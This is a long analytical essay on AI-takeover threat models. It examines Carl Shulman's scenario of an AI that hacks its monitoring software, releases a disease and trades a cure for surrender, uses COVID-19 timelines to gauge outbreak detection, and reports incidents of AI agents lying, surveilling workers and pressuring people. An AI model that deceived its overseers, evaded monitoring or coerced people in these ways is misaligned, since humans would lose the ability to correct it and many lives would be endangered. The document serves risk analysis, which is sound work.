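In Carl Shulman's account, the AI spreads a disease, keeps the cure and offers it to those who surrender. Sable hands out treatments without anyone learning that it started the disease, but Shulman's AI wants people to know that it controls both the disease and the cure. Shulman described the idea in June 2023 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, almost two years before *AI 2027* came out.

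Shulman gave an argument rather than a story with dates and characters. He thought that if a takeover is likely, it shouldn't be very hard to describe roughly how one could happen. When Patel raised the chess comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares later used in their book, Shulman answered that you can still describe how strong players build a position. He assumed that an AI would bargain at least as well as effective human politicians. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

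### Why a government might not bomb the data centres

In Shulman's account, many AI systems share an interest in taking over, so none of them stops the others, and together they hack the servers they run on. Those servers also run the software that people use to monitor and correct AI systems. Once the AIs control that software, people keep receiving reassuring reports and may keep building chips and robots for hostile AIs. If the AIs can wait, they take over when there are enough robots, much as in *AI 2027*. The disease matters if they move early, either because they fear discovery or because newer AIs are about to replace them.

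At that stage the AIs are clever but physically weak, and a few missiles could destroy the buildings that house them. Shulman gave the example of a model with 80 terabytes of weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The leading chips of 2023 held 80 or 160 gigabytes each, so the model would need between 500 and 1,000 of them and could not hide on a gaming computer. Smaller versions could run on fewer chips but would lose some of its abilities.

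The AIs therefore need a weapon that depends more on knowledge than on factories, and Shulman thought disease fitted this need better than any other weapon of mass destruction. An AI that could kill most of humanity would be "playing at the level of the superpowers". A government that discovered the AI was disloyal could still bomb the data centres, but it would have to consider whether the AI would kill most of its citizens in return.

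Shulman thought this threat would hold off an attack while the AI built robots that could survive without people, but would not be enough to take over the world. Such a standoff would be less stable than nuclear deterrence between two countries, because the AI would get stronger every month. A government that understood this might decide to strike early, whatever the consequences.

The threat also has to be believable. A country can prove it has a nuclear bomb by testing one in a desert, but a government that has only heard about a disease might think the AI is bluffing. If the AI releases the disease to prove that it is real, it can no longer bargain by threatening to release it.

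### Bargaining after the attack has begun

A cure would solve that last problem. Shulman suggested that the AI could develop a countermeasure first, then release a disease that would probably kill people soon but not immediately. Everyone would see that those who surrendered lived while the others died. Even after releasing the disease, the AI could still choose whom to spare, as Germany could when it threatened Utrecht.

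The AI could also bargain with anyone. Shulman spoke of people surrendering "themselves or their states", so a province or a regiment could accept an offer that its government had refused.

In Shulman's account, a rogue AI would combine the threat with rewards. Countries that were behind in AI might give it land, workers and server farms in return for technology that would help them catch up. Patel hoped that no government, not even China's or Russia's, would be foolish enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would have plausible arguments, could threaten individual leaders, and could point out that if one country refused, another might accept. He expected less from propaganda. People resist persuasion fairly well, he said, and a superhuman chatbot would be only one tool among several.

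### How much trust a surrender requires

Patel objected that a government should prefer losing most of its population to handing all power to the AI, since takeover was obviously what the AI wanted. Shulman thought leaders would find the choice harder, because they would be comparing certain death now with promises that might be true. He agreed that they would have difficulty checking those promises.

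A simple model shows when surrender would save more lives. Let s be the share of the population that would survive if the government refused, and q the chance that the AI would keep its promise to spare everyone. If a broken promise means that everyone dies, surrender leaves more people alive on average when

q > s

A government that cares about freedom will want better odds before it surrenders. For example, if it counts a life under the AI as worth half a free one, it should surrender only when q is greater than 2s.

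| Share who survive a refusal | Trust needed, counting only lives | Trust needed if life under the AI counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, as in Clymer's pandemic | above 3% | above 6% |
| 25% | above 25% | above 50% |
| 60% | above 60% | no promise is enough |
| 90%, as in Sable's first six months | above 90% | no promise is enough |

Shulman and Patel could therefore both be right, about different diseases. Even a very doubtful promise is worth accepting if almost everyone who refuses will die, but there is much less reason to accept if most people would survive. An AI that wants people to surrender has a reason to make its disease deadlier, or at least to make them believe that it is. In the first weeks, governments would have to guess both numbers. A refusal might also only postpone the next attack, which would make s smaller than the death rate suggests.

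Doctors can test the cure by giving it to patients and seeing whether they recover, but nobody can test a promise that the AI will still treat people well ten years later, when robots may have made them unnecessary. While some countries are still deciding, the AI has a good reason to treat the first countries to surrender well, because the others are watching, but that reason disappears when the last country surrenders.

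The AI has a similar problem with governments. One that received the cure could try to copy it and go back to fighting, so the AI would probably demand weapons or territory first. The more it demanded in advance, the more its offer would look like a trap. (How governments might prepare for such an offer comes later.)

### The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire

Shulman expected human factions, each pursuing its own interests, to carry out much of humanity's subjugation. His precedent was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire between 1519 and 1521. The small Spanish force had better weapons and could win local battles, but it would have perished if everyone had fought it. Instead, it became the centre of a coalition of peoples who already resented Aztec rule and who made up most of the army. Spain gradually subjugated these allies as well.

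He is right about the numbers. In 1521 about a thousand Spaniards besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with 50,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies, so at least 97 percent of the besiegers were local. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), writes that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the empire for decades. They first fought the Spaniards, then joined them, bringing tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food and a safe place to retreat to.

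It is less clear that the Spaniards were in charge. According to a review on the history website Not Even Past, the historian Matthew Restall argues that the Tlaxcaltecs chose the route to the capital. They detoured to the city of Cholula and massacred its lords, who had recently deserted them for the Aztecs. In HistoryNet's summary, Restall sees the Spanish commander, Hernán Cortés, as "a mediocre captain" who managed to survive a civil war among Indigenous peoples.

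This strengthens Shulman's argument in one respect, because it suggests that an invader doesn't need superhuman cunning if its allies have their own reasons to fight. But such allies can also leave. On 30 June 1520 the Aztecs caught the Spaniards trying to sneak out of the capital and killed half of them, according to University of Warwick lecture notes. Cortés regrouped in Tlaxcala, where his hosts could probably have destroyed what remained of his force. An AI that relied on allied governments might also go through weeks when its survival depended on their decisions.

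The Tlaxcaltecs also misunderstood what they were joining. As Carballo explains, a victorious city in their world taxed its subjects but did not try to run their politics or religion, whereas Spain was building an empire it would rule directly. Governments that know only human conquerors could make a similar mistake about an AI.

But Shulman's summary of what happened to the allies is a little too simple. For the rest of the century, the Tlaxcaltecs pressed for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic", and presented themselves as steadfastly loyal to Spain to help their case. They had bargaining power because they kept helping Spain in wars from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. An AI with enough robots would not need such help.

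Shulman did not mention smallpox in his comparison, although it makes the resemblance closer, because the disease weakened a large state shortly before a small Spanish force and its allies conquered it. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan after the Aztecs defeated the Spanish, and it killed the new ruler, Cuitláhuac. It contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*.

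But Cortés did not plan the epidemic and had no cure to offer. Smallpox killed his allies too, and the Tlaxcaltecs had joined him months before it arrived. The conquest is decent evidence that an outsider can profit from an epidemic and a divided population, but it isn't evidence about whether people would surrender for a cure.

### Vietnam, Afghanistan and the chances of a rebellion

Patel pointed out that the Vietcong and the Taliban had beaten the United States with old weapons and far fewer resources. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in Vietnam or Afghanistan, but that ethical, legal and reputational limits on their conduct made it hard to stop ordinary-looking people from attacking them one at a time.

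He thought an AI would be overwhelmingly strong at this. It would not be bound by those limits, and it could pay attention to everyone at once through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. Once a government had surrendered, the AI could detect any rebellion immediately and kill the rebels. Shulman saw no chance of humans fighting back successfully at that point, as they do in the *Terminator* films, so people would have to prevent a takeover much earlier.

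The answer assumes that restraint did much to save the insurgents. The Soviet Union showed much less restraint in Afghanistan in the 1980s, in a war that killed perhaps a million Afghans or more, and still withdrew. Afghan fighters could retreat across the border to Pakistan, and foreign governments sent them weapons. The Vietcong also had outside support. An AI that ruled only the countries that had surrendered would face the same difficulty, because other countries could arm its opponents.

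Shulman also assumes that the surveillance works, which requires people to carry charged phones and somebody to keep the electricity and mobile networks running. That is plausible in a country that surrendered early and received the cure. In a country that refused and lost half its people, many phones would soon run out of power. The AI would then have its weakest surveillance where people were most likely to resist, at least until it had enough drones and other sensors of its own.

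### A seed that could regrow industry

Shulman feared that the threat of its own destruction would deter an AI less than it deters a government. A government that destroys its enemy expects to be destroyed too, and an AI that kills the people who keep it running should expect the same. But developers constantly create and delete copies of AI systems during training, so an AI may not care much whether any particular copy survives. It may be satisfied if some copies remain, along with enough industry to start again.

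He called that industry a seed. It might be a few remote facilities with enough equipment to build the tools that build other tools. It could be less efficient than today's specialised factories, as long as it made parts faster than they wore out. An AI with several such seeds could start a nuclear war or release a disease that killed everyone, then rebuild from what was left.

growth rate = share of machines built each year − share that wear out

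If a seed builds 15 new machines a year for every 100 it has, and 10 wear out, it grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years. If it builds 10 and 15 wear out, it halves in about the same time. A seed with a millionth of the world's industrial capacity would need 20 doublings to replace what the war had destroyed. That would take 20 years at one doubling a year, the rate *AI 2027* estimates for an autonomous robot economy, but around 280 years at 5 percent growth. The AI could wait that long only if it could also make new chips.

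Shulman acknowledged the idea's main limitation, which is that a seed would have to be very large with current technology. To make a small one, the AI would first have to develop more advanced technology. He imagined something like a future 3D printer, flexible enough to replace many specialised machines.

This limit matters most for the early takeover in which Shulman thought disease would be useful. An AI that attacks because it is about to be discovered has had little time to invent such technology or build a large seed in secret. If such an AI killed everyone, it would destroy itself too, so a government might reasonably doubt a threat to do so. Offering a cure suits the AI better because it keeps alive the people whose work the AI still needs.

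Patel asked whether the AI's dependence on global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman thought this dependence would help somewhat if the AI revealed itself early, but hardly at all if people didn't know they were building things for it. He thought the supply chains would be most useful before any attack, when governments could use them to regulate the development of dangerous AI.

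### Proxies who might change sides

A single helper can expose a secret plan. If each of 100 helpers had an independent 1 percent chance of going to the police, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did. With 1,000 helpers, it would be almost certain. Shulman expected an AI to hire people online, some of them criminals, under false pretences. Helpers hired this way would have less to report because they wouldn't know whom they were working for.

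Once the AI has revealed itself, a single informer matters less. The danger then is that an allied army with the cure will change sides. Shulman thought an AI could manage with fewer allies if it made them stronger. He recalled casualty ratios of around 100 to 1 in the American invasions of Iraq, and attributed much of that to accurate weapons. But stronger allies could also do more damage if they changed sides, unless the AI kept control of the weapons.

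Hiring strangers has become much easier since 2023. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported that early on, more than 160,000 people were offering their services and only 81 AI agents were posting jobs. By early December, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, roughly one for every 10,000 people on Earth.

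Most of the employers are still human, judging by labels that nobody could verify. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports an analysis of 779 listings by Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT. Their posters had labelled 676 as coming from humans and only 72 as coming from AI agents. One listing offered €9 to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes and record a video. Someone did it, although the listing gave no reason. Shulman's plan requires people like this, but it also requires people who will do something difficult or dangerous.

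AI systems have also begun to act as employers for longer periods. According to Fortune (2026), an AI agent run by Andon Labs advertised a barista job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Another Andon Labs agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their wages, so their pay does not depend on Luna. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna also lied about the shop's activities, spied on employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An agent this erratic would have trouble running a conspiracy, though later systems will probably make fewer mistakes.

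In a larger case of deception, a commercial influence service used Anthropic's Claude to run 100 invented political personas, according to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Exploited to Operate 100+ Fake Political Personas* (2025). Claude decided when the personas would comment on or share posts, and they interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. People chose the aims and paid for the service, so the case is evidence of what an AI can organise but not of its own goals.

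In a lawsuit described in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user's delusions and death* (2026), the family of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide, alleges that Google's Gemini convinced him that he had to free it from captivity and sent him on violent missions. He allegedly went armed to an area near Miami airport to intercept a truck, which never appeared. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. If the allegations are true, a chatbot can lead a vulnerable person to prepare for violence without paying or threatening him, but someone that deluded would be an unreliable helper.

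The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, an Anthropic model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer who was not involved in the test. It says no harm resulted.

Unlike Clymer's recruits, the workers in these cases could turn down a strange job or resign from the shop without risking their lives.

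## COVID-19 as a measure of how fast the world notices and reports an outbreak

In each of the four scenarios, what people can do about the disease depends partly on how soon they notice it. COVID-19 is the best recent measure of how long that takes. It gives dates for when doctors saw something odd, officials reported it and other countries decided whether to act. It is a poor guide to how quickly governments would identify an attacker, because nobody has shown that it was an attack.

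The most careful chronology is in *COVID-19* (2021), the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The World Health Organization (WHO) convened the Panel at its member states' request, and the Panel drew on published studies, interviews and WHO's internal documents. WHO's own account is the *Timeline of WHO's Response to COVID-19* (2020), published by PAHO, its regional office for the Americas.

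### From the first patients to the pandemic label

| Date | Event | Days since first known admission |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2019 | The earliest of 41 patients with confirmed COVID-19 enters hospital in Wuhan, China | 0 |
| 24 December | Doctors send a puzzling patient's sample to a private laboratory | 8 |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission warns the city's hospitals | 14 |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak | 15 |
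| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments | 20 |
| 11 January | The virus's genome becomes public | 26 |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China | 28 |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm that the virus spreads between people | 35 |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down | 38 |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency | 45 |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | 86 |

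Wuhan's doctors quickly noticed the unusual pneumonia, within about two weeks of the first known admission. Commercial sequencing soon found signs of a virus related to the one that caused the 2003 SARS epidemic. A Chinese business publication reported one of the health commission's notices the morning after it was issued.

WHO then heard about the outbreak in three ways on the same day. Taiwan's disease control agency had seen the news reports and emailed to ask for more information. A system that scans public sources picked up a translated article on ProMED, a website for disease alerts. WHO's office in China read a public bulletin from the Wuhan health commission. All three came from information that was already public, and none was a notification from the Chinese government.

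The table's day count starts too late, because the virus was spreading before the first confirmed patient reached a hospital. Genetic studies suggest that it began circulating some weeks earlier, probably in November. If it started in the middle of that month, WHO heard about it after about six weeks, and it took about nine weeks for Chinese experts to confirm that it was contagious. Nine weeks is about three times the 21-day recognition delay in the invented attack of 10 April.

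The slowest step in January was confirming that people could infect each other. There were signs of this before the new year. A woman treated on 26 December had visited the seafood market that officials first suspected, but her husband and son, whose chest scans resembled hers, had not. Later studies could link only 55 to 66 percent of the early confirmed cases to the market. On 14 January, according to PAHO, WHO said that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible" but also tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of it. The Panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume that the virus was spreading between people, since new respiratory infections are usually contagious.

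Scientists worked faster than officials, but their results took time to reach other countries. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January. A laboratory in Shanghai submitted a complete sequence to an open database on 5 January, but it did not become public until 11 January. WHO published its first protocol for a diagnostic test on 13 January. Other countries could therefore have started preparing tests up to nine days earlier.

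### What the International Health Regulations require

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report health emergencies to WHO. Local officials must immediately pass on essential information about unexpected disease or deaths. National authorities have 48 hours from receiving a report of an urgent event to assess it. If they conclude that it may be an international emergency, they must notify WHO within another 24 hours.

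An event passes that test if it meets at least two of four conditions:

- a serious impact on public health
- an unusual or unexpected character
- a significant risk of spreading to other countries
- a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade

Under Article 6, as published by the Council of the EU, the state must also report any health measures it has taken in response. An unexplained pneumonia in a city of 11 million people with an international airport probably met two of the conditions by the end of December.

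Under the rules, WHO can also follow up reports from sources other than the affected state and ask its government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. Chinese officials gave it details of 44 cases that day. But WHO can't send investigators into a country without permission. It reached an agreement on 15 January to visit Wuhan, and its first mission arrived on 20 January.

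The highest alarm under the IHR was then a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one after hearing from a committee of outside experts, and the affected state may present its views to the committee. The 15-member committee could not agree on 22 January and was evenly split when it met again the next day, partly because, as PAHO explains, the rules offered no intermediate level of warning. The director-general declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. The Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January.

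These deadlines are short. A government that used all of its 72 hours would let an outbreak that doubles every five days grow by about half. But the clock starts only when the information reaches national officials. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a research protocol, distinguishes a country's capacity to detect an outbreak and report it to the national level from its willingness to tell other countries. A deadline for notifying WHO won't help if a provincial hospital has no laboratory, or if a mayor withholds a report to avoid disrupting a holiday season.

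The Panel went further, concluding that the IHR slowed the response because WHO had to keep some information confidential and verify it step by step while news of the outbreak was already spreading online. Sudhvir Singh, who led a later analysis of the chronology, made a similar complaint in the Panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* (2021). He thought some of the IHR's obligations were too imprecise and others did too little to push governments to act.

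### What a week is worth

Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people and the total doubles every five days. One percent of humanity is 80 million people, or 80,000 times as many, so:

log₂(80,000) ≈ 16.29 doublings

16.29 × 5 days ≈ 81.4 days

The share of humanity infected would pass 1 percent on day 82. The outbreak would look quite small for the first two months, since only about 4 million people, or one in 2,000, would have caught the disease by day 60.

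If people notice the outbreak a week earlier and act a week earlier, they face fewer infections by a factor of:

2^(7/5) ≈ 2.6

Measures that would have stopped the outbreak at 80 million infections would stop it at about 30 million if they began a week earlier. If the disease killed half of those it infected, the earlier start would save around 25 million lives.

A doubling time of five days is reasonable for an outbreak like COVID-19. Known cases outside China rose from 98 on 30 January to 176 on 4 February, a doubling time of just under six days. The Panel's *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021) reports that cases in the United States were doubling every 2.68 days by the first week of March, although some of that growth probably came from wider testing. At that speed, an outbreak would grow sixfold each week and go from 1,000 infections to 1 percent of humanity in 44 days.

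The same arithmetic shows which of the delays in early 2020 mattered most.

| Delay | Days | Growth at a five-day doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First known admission to Wuhan's warning to hospitals | 14 | 7× |
| Report to WHO to confirmation of human transmission | 20 | 16× |
| Confirmation to emergency declaration | 10 | 4× |
| Emergency declaration to pandemic label | 41 | 290× |

The actual growth after 30 January was much smaller than 290-fold, because China's lockdown sharply reduced transmission. WHO counted 118,000 cases on 11 March, though the true number was higher. But most other countries did little in those 41 days, even though WHO had given their governments the strongest warning it legally could, and in many of them the virus spread largely unchecked.

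The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and gave two explanations for the delay. Many governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. Some also misunderstood WHO's alarm. WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on 11 March had no legal effect, because the IHR did not use the term, but a strikingly large number of countries began concerted action only after that.

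A few countries had moved much earlier. Thailand opened its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it confirmed a case. Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January, the day before its first confirmed case. Most of the early responders had experience with SARS or MERS, which are also dangerous coronavirus diseases. They had the same public information as everyone else, so better detection would not by itself have made the slower countries act.

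Formal measures of preparedness did not predict which countries would act quickly. According to the Panel, the United States had the highest score on the Global Health Security Index, an academic ranking of countries' readiness for epidemics, but declared a national emergency only on 13 March, more than seven weeks after its first confirmed case. The Panel thought such rankings did not account for political leadership, trust in government or speed.

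### The amended rules and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement

WHO's member states adopted amendments to the IHR in June 2024. According to WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), these were to enter into force on 19 September 2025 for most countries, and a year later for four that had rejected an earlier set of changes. The best-known amendment adds a higher alarm, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international emergency in which a contagious disease meets four further conditions:

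- it has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so
- it is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so
- it requires rapid and coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, WHO need not wait until hospitals are full. In February 2020 the new category would have let the director-general issue a second legal alert, and some governments might have reacted to that sooner than they reacted to the word "pandemic" in March. It would not have helped the committee that split evenly on 23 January, because the amendments add a higher level of warning and the members lacked a lower one.

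The United States told WHO on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, that it rejected the amendments to the International Health Regulations, according to a Reuters report in New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy's health minister rejected all the amendments in a letter dated the same day, according to 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the changes threatened America's sovereign right to set its own health policy. His objection is hard to reconcile with the text, which defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice" and affirms states' sovereign right to make their own health laws.

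Other governments needed time to adopt the changes at home. Germany's constitution required a separate law, which the Bundestag passed but the upper house also had to approve, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations*.

A country that rejects the amendments stays under the old rules, which already contained the 24-hour deadline. The American withdrawal from WHO, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 and which took effect a year later, probably matters more. A country outside WHO may get less information or get it later. WHO sent its detailed notice about Wuhan on 5 January 2020 through a system for its member states, although it published a report for everyone else the same day. WHO also loses its formal tie to one of the world's largest public health agencies.

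The Pandemic Agreement is a separate treaty, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025. It is not yet in force, and countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them. Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 World Health Assembly and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026).

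The main dispute is about what poorer countries would get in exchange. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want companies to be allowed to use the genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries object that nobody could then hold a company to its obligations. In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and what a country must do when it detects such a pathogen. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, found delegates calm and in no hurry. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target; ratification would come after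 that.

In the first weeks of an outbreak, the annex could matter more than the new category of emergency. China shared the genome in January 2020 without any such agreement, which allowed laboratories abroad to make tests. A country that expects to get the vaccine last has less reason to share a genome that quickly, and an outbreak that doubles every five days would grow about 3.5-fold during a nine-day delay.

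### Finding an outbreak sooner

In 2021 the physician Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the public health authorities within one more day, and complete the first steps of its response within another seven. In 2023 Aaron Bochner and colleagues applied the target to 41 outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, and found that 11 met all three deadlines.

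Wuhan in 2019 would have met the target for notification but missed the one for detection. The city's warning came 14 days after even the first known admission, instead of seven, and more than six weeks after the middle of November. In response, officials closed and cleaned the market almost at once, but they did not lock down the city until 24 days after the warning to hospitals.

Unlike the preparedness rankings, the target has the advantage of measuring what happened in real emergencies. But a country might be unable to meet the first deadline, however well it prepares. A natural outbreak may begin with one infected person, and a week later nobody may be ill enough for a doctor to notice.

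Testing sewage can reveal an infection before doctors diagnose anyone. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage although no doctor had reported a case of paralysis, and the health authorities offered extra vaccine doses to the city's young children. Those scientists were testing for a known virus, but to find an unknown one, a laboratory has to sequence all kinds of genetic material and look for anything that resembles a dangerous pathogen or is suddenly becoming more common. This takes far more sequencing, because human viruses make up only a tiny part of the genetic material in sewage.

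How much time this would save depends on the disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are infected, the total doubles every five days, and sequencing gives a clear signal once one resident in 1,000 has been infected. The signal would come after about 17 days. If the disease causes serious illness within a week, doctors will probably notice it first. If it causes only a mild cold for the first month, like the virus in the Sable story, sewage sequencing would detect it about 13 days before hospitals did, with about a sixth as many people infected. Taking a week to process each sample would use up about half of that lead.

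To look for diseases arriving from abroad, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) have collected nasal swabs at airports from volunteers on international flights since 2021, and they later added wastewater from aircraft. In its first months the programme found two new forms of the Omicron variant of COVID-19, one of them a week and the other about six weeks before anyone else reported them in the United States. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows more than 300-fold in six weeks. Here too, the laboratories were looking for variants of a virus they knew, so the result shows that travellers are a good sample of what is circulating abroad, but it is weaker evidence that testing them would reveal an entirely new pathogen.

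The Panel recommended making genetic sequencing available locally, so that doctors who see an unusual cluster of cases would not have to send samples to a distant laboratory. Wuhan's doctors sent theirs to a private laboratory in Guangzhou, hundreds of kilometres away, which still found signs of a new virus within days. For a disease that makes people seriously ill, local sequencing might help more than monitoring sewage or airports, because the patients are already in hospital and their doctors are worried. Continuous environmental sequencing, which Buterin lists among his defences, would also cover people who never see a doctor.

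All of these methods shorten the time before the first warning, which accounts for a factor of 7 in the table of delays, or considerably more if the virus had been spreading since November. They would not shorten the 41 days after the emergency declaration, except perhaps by giving hesitant governments clearer evidence.

### What would be different in an attack

The IHR would still apply to a deliberate outbreak. The amended text defines disease as an illness "irrespective of origin or source", so a government would have to report the outbreak within the same deadlines as a natural one. But the text excludes law enforcement and security measures from its definition of a health measure, so the search for whoever caused the outbreak falls to other institutions under other rules.

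Governments might act faster than they did in 2020. COVID-19 killed roughly 1% or fewer of the people it infected, and in February a cautious official could still hope it would be like a bad influenza season. The disease in Clymer's story fills hospitals in 30 cities with dying patients, so nobody would have that hope for long. The governments in his story lock down within days, and nothing in the history of COVID-19 makes that implausible. The lost month is therefore better evidence about a mild or slow disease, such as Sable's during its first weeks, than about one like Clymer's.

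The 30 cities would also make containment harder. In January 2020 the known outbreak was centred on one city, and China could close it and send in help from the rest of the country. If a disease appeared in many countries at once, none of them could count on help from healthy neighbours, and closing borders would achieve less. But more doctors would see the first patients, and at least some would work in hospitals with excellent laboratories. Detection would then depend less on one local health commission and on whether its superiors were willing to hear bad news.

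The record is less encouraging about whether governments would work together once they knew about an outbreak. In Clymer's scenario, the United States and China agree an emergency treaty within days of the outbreak. In 2020 the two countries blamed each other for the virus, and almost seven years later governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory accident. Vaccines could be made without settling that question, but governments responding to an attack by an AI would need to know where the pathogen came from to know which data centres to shut down.

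Almost everything that worked in early 2020 also relied on a functioning society. Scientists held teleconferences, factories made tests, and most power stations and telephone networks ran normally. WHO was organising expert calls within ten days of learning about the outbreak. These methods would be available early in any of the scenarios, while most people were still well, but would become less reliable as the staff who run them fell ill.

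## Whether a less lethal attack gives more warning

The four scenarios only partly support the expectation that a disease that leaves more people alive also leaves them more time to respond. The table compares the scenarios by pre-attack warning, recognition delay and response window. A dagger marks an inference from a scenario's dates or events.

| | *AI 2027* | Clymer's story | The Sable story | Shulman's early takeover |
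|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI controls before the release | Armies, drones and robot factories | Data centres, hidden bases and human recruits | Escaped copies, a popular AI service and human helpers | The servers it runs on, the disease and the cure |
| Share dead, and over what time | Most people, within hours of the trigger | 20% by the time of the offer, 97% by January 2027 | 10% in six months, more over the next two years | No figure or time given |
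| Who or what deals with survivors | Drones | Human soldiers | AI-designed treatments that people keep needing | Human factions that surrendered or made deals |
| First public sign | A leaked memo in October 2027 | A whistleblower's accusation | Cyberattacks blamed on human hackers | The AI's own threat or demonstration† |
| Pre-attack warning | About two years, counting from the new factories† | A few months at most† | Five months at most† | Possibly none† |
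| Recognition delay | Until people start dying† | About a day, but much longer to identify the attacker | Never ends† | Short, because the AI announces itself† |
| Response window | Hours at most† | About six months† | Never opens† | Depends on the bargaining† |

The attack that kills fastest comes after the longest visible preparation. The mildest disease leaves people no time to respond, although 90 percent of them are still alive after six months. The dates in these scenarios are invented, so the pattern alone proves nothing, but the reasons behind it are worth testing.

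### Staying alive and having time to act

The argument for expecting more time is that some people are still at work after the release, whereas a synchronized kill would leave nobody able to respond. In Clymer's story, governments probably have about a month to act before the AI makes its offer. Sable's victims keep their hospitals, armies and parliaments for more than two years.

But the time for which institutions survive is only part of the calculation:

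response window = time until people can no longer act − recognition delay

A milder disease takes longer to disable governments, but it can also take longer to recognize as man-made. Suppose a severe disease disables governments after 90 days, but doctors conclude within 5 days that somebody made it. That leaves 85 days of warning. A milder disease might leave governments working for a year but pass for a natural outbreak for 300 days, which leaves 65 days of warning.

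Long delays of this kind are quite possible. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, points out that more than a century later, nobody has settled where the 1918 influenza began. Ordinary epidemiology is even less suited to showing that an AI helped create a disease. If a company ran the AI for its customers, the company's records might show what happened, but only if it had kept them, found the relevant ones and was willing to hand them over.

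The delay before people recognize the attack depends on the attacker's aim at least as much as on the death rate. An AI that wants people to surrender can't stay hidden, and Shulman's AI ends the delay when it makes its demands. Sable wants people to keep working and trusting it, so it never has a reason to reveal itself.

### What an AI can skip if it kills fewer people

The case against expecting more warning concerns the period before the release. An attack that spares people also spares some of the workers who keep the AI running, so the AI needs fewer robots before it begins. Suppose again that 30 million people keep today's AI systems running, that deaths fall evenly among them and that one robot replaces one worker. Then:

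robots needed = 30 million × share of people killed

A disease that kills 10 percent requires 3 million robots, which the factories in *AI 2027* could build in three months at their initial rate of a million a month. One that kills 97 percent requires 29 million robots and 29 months. Each additional tenth of the population adds three months during which people could notice what the AI is building. (Sick workers would also need replacing, which makes a mild but disabling disease more expensive for the AI than its death toll suggests.)

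Clymer's U3 is an exception to this rule, because it lets ordinary industry collapse and relies on what it has stored. The rule applies to an AI like Sable, which needs power stations and chip factories to keep running throughout. Both AIs attack much sooner than one that waits for robots to replace everybody.

Preparation is harder to see if the AI relies on human helpers instead of robots. A factory system that makes a million robots a month needs mines, suppliers and investors, and would show up clearly in satellite images. A thousand recruits would be only one in every 8 million people, though each recruit adds to the risk of a leak.

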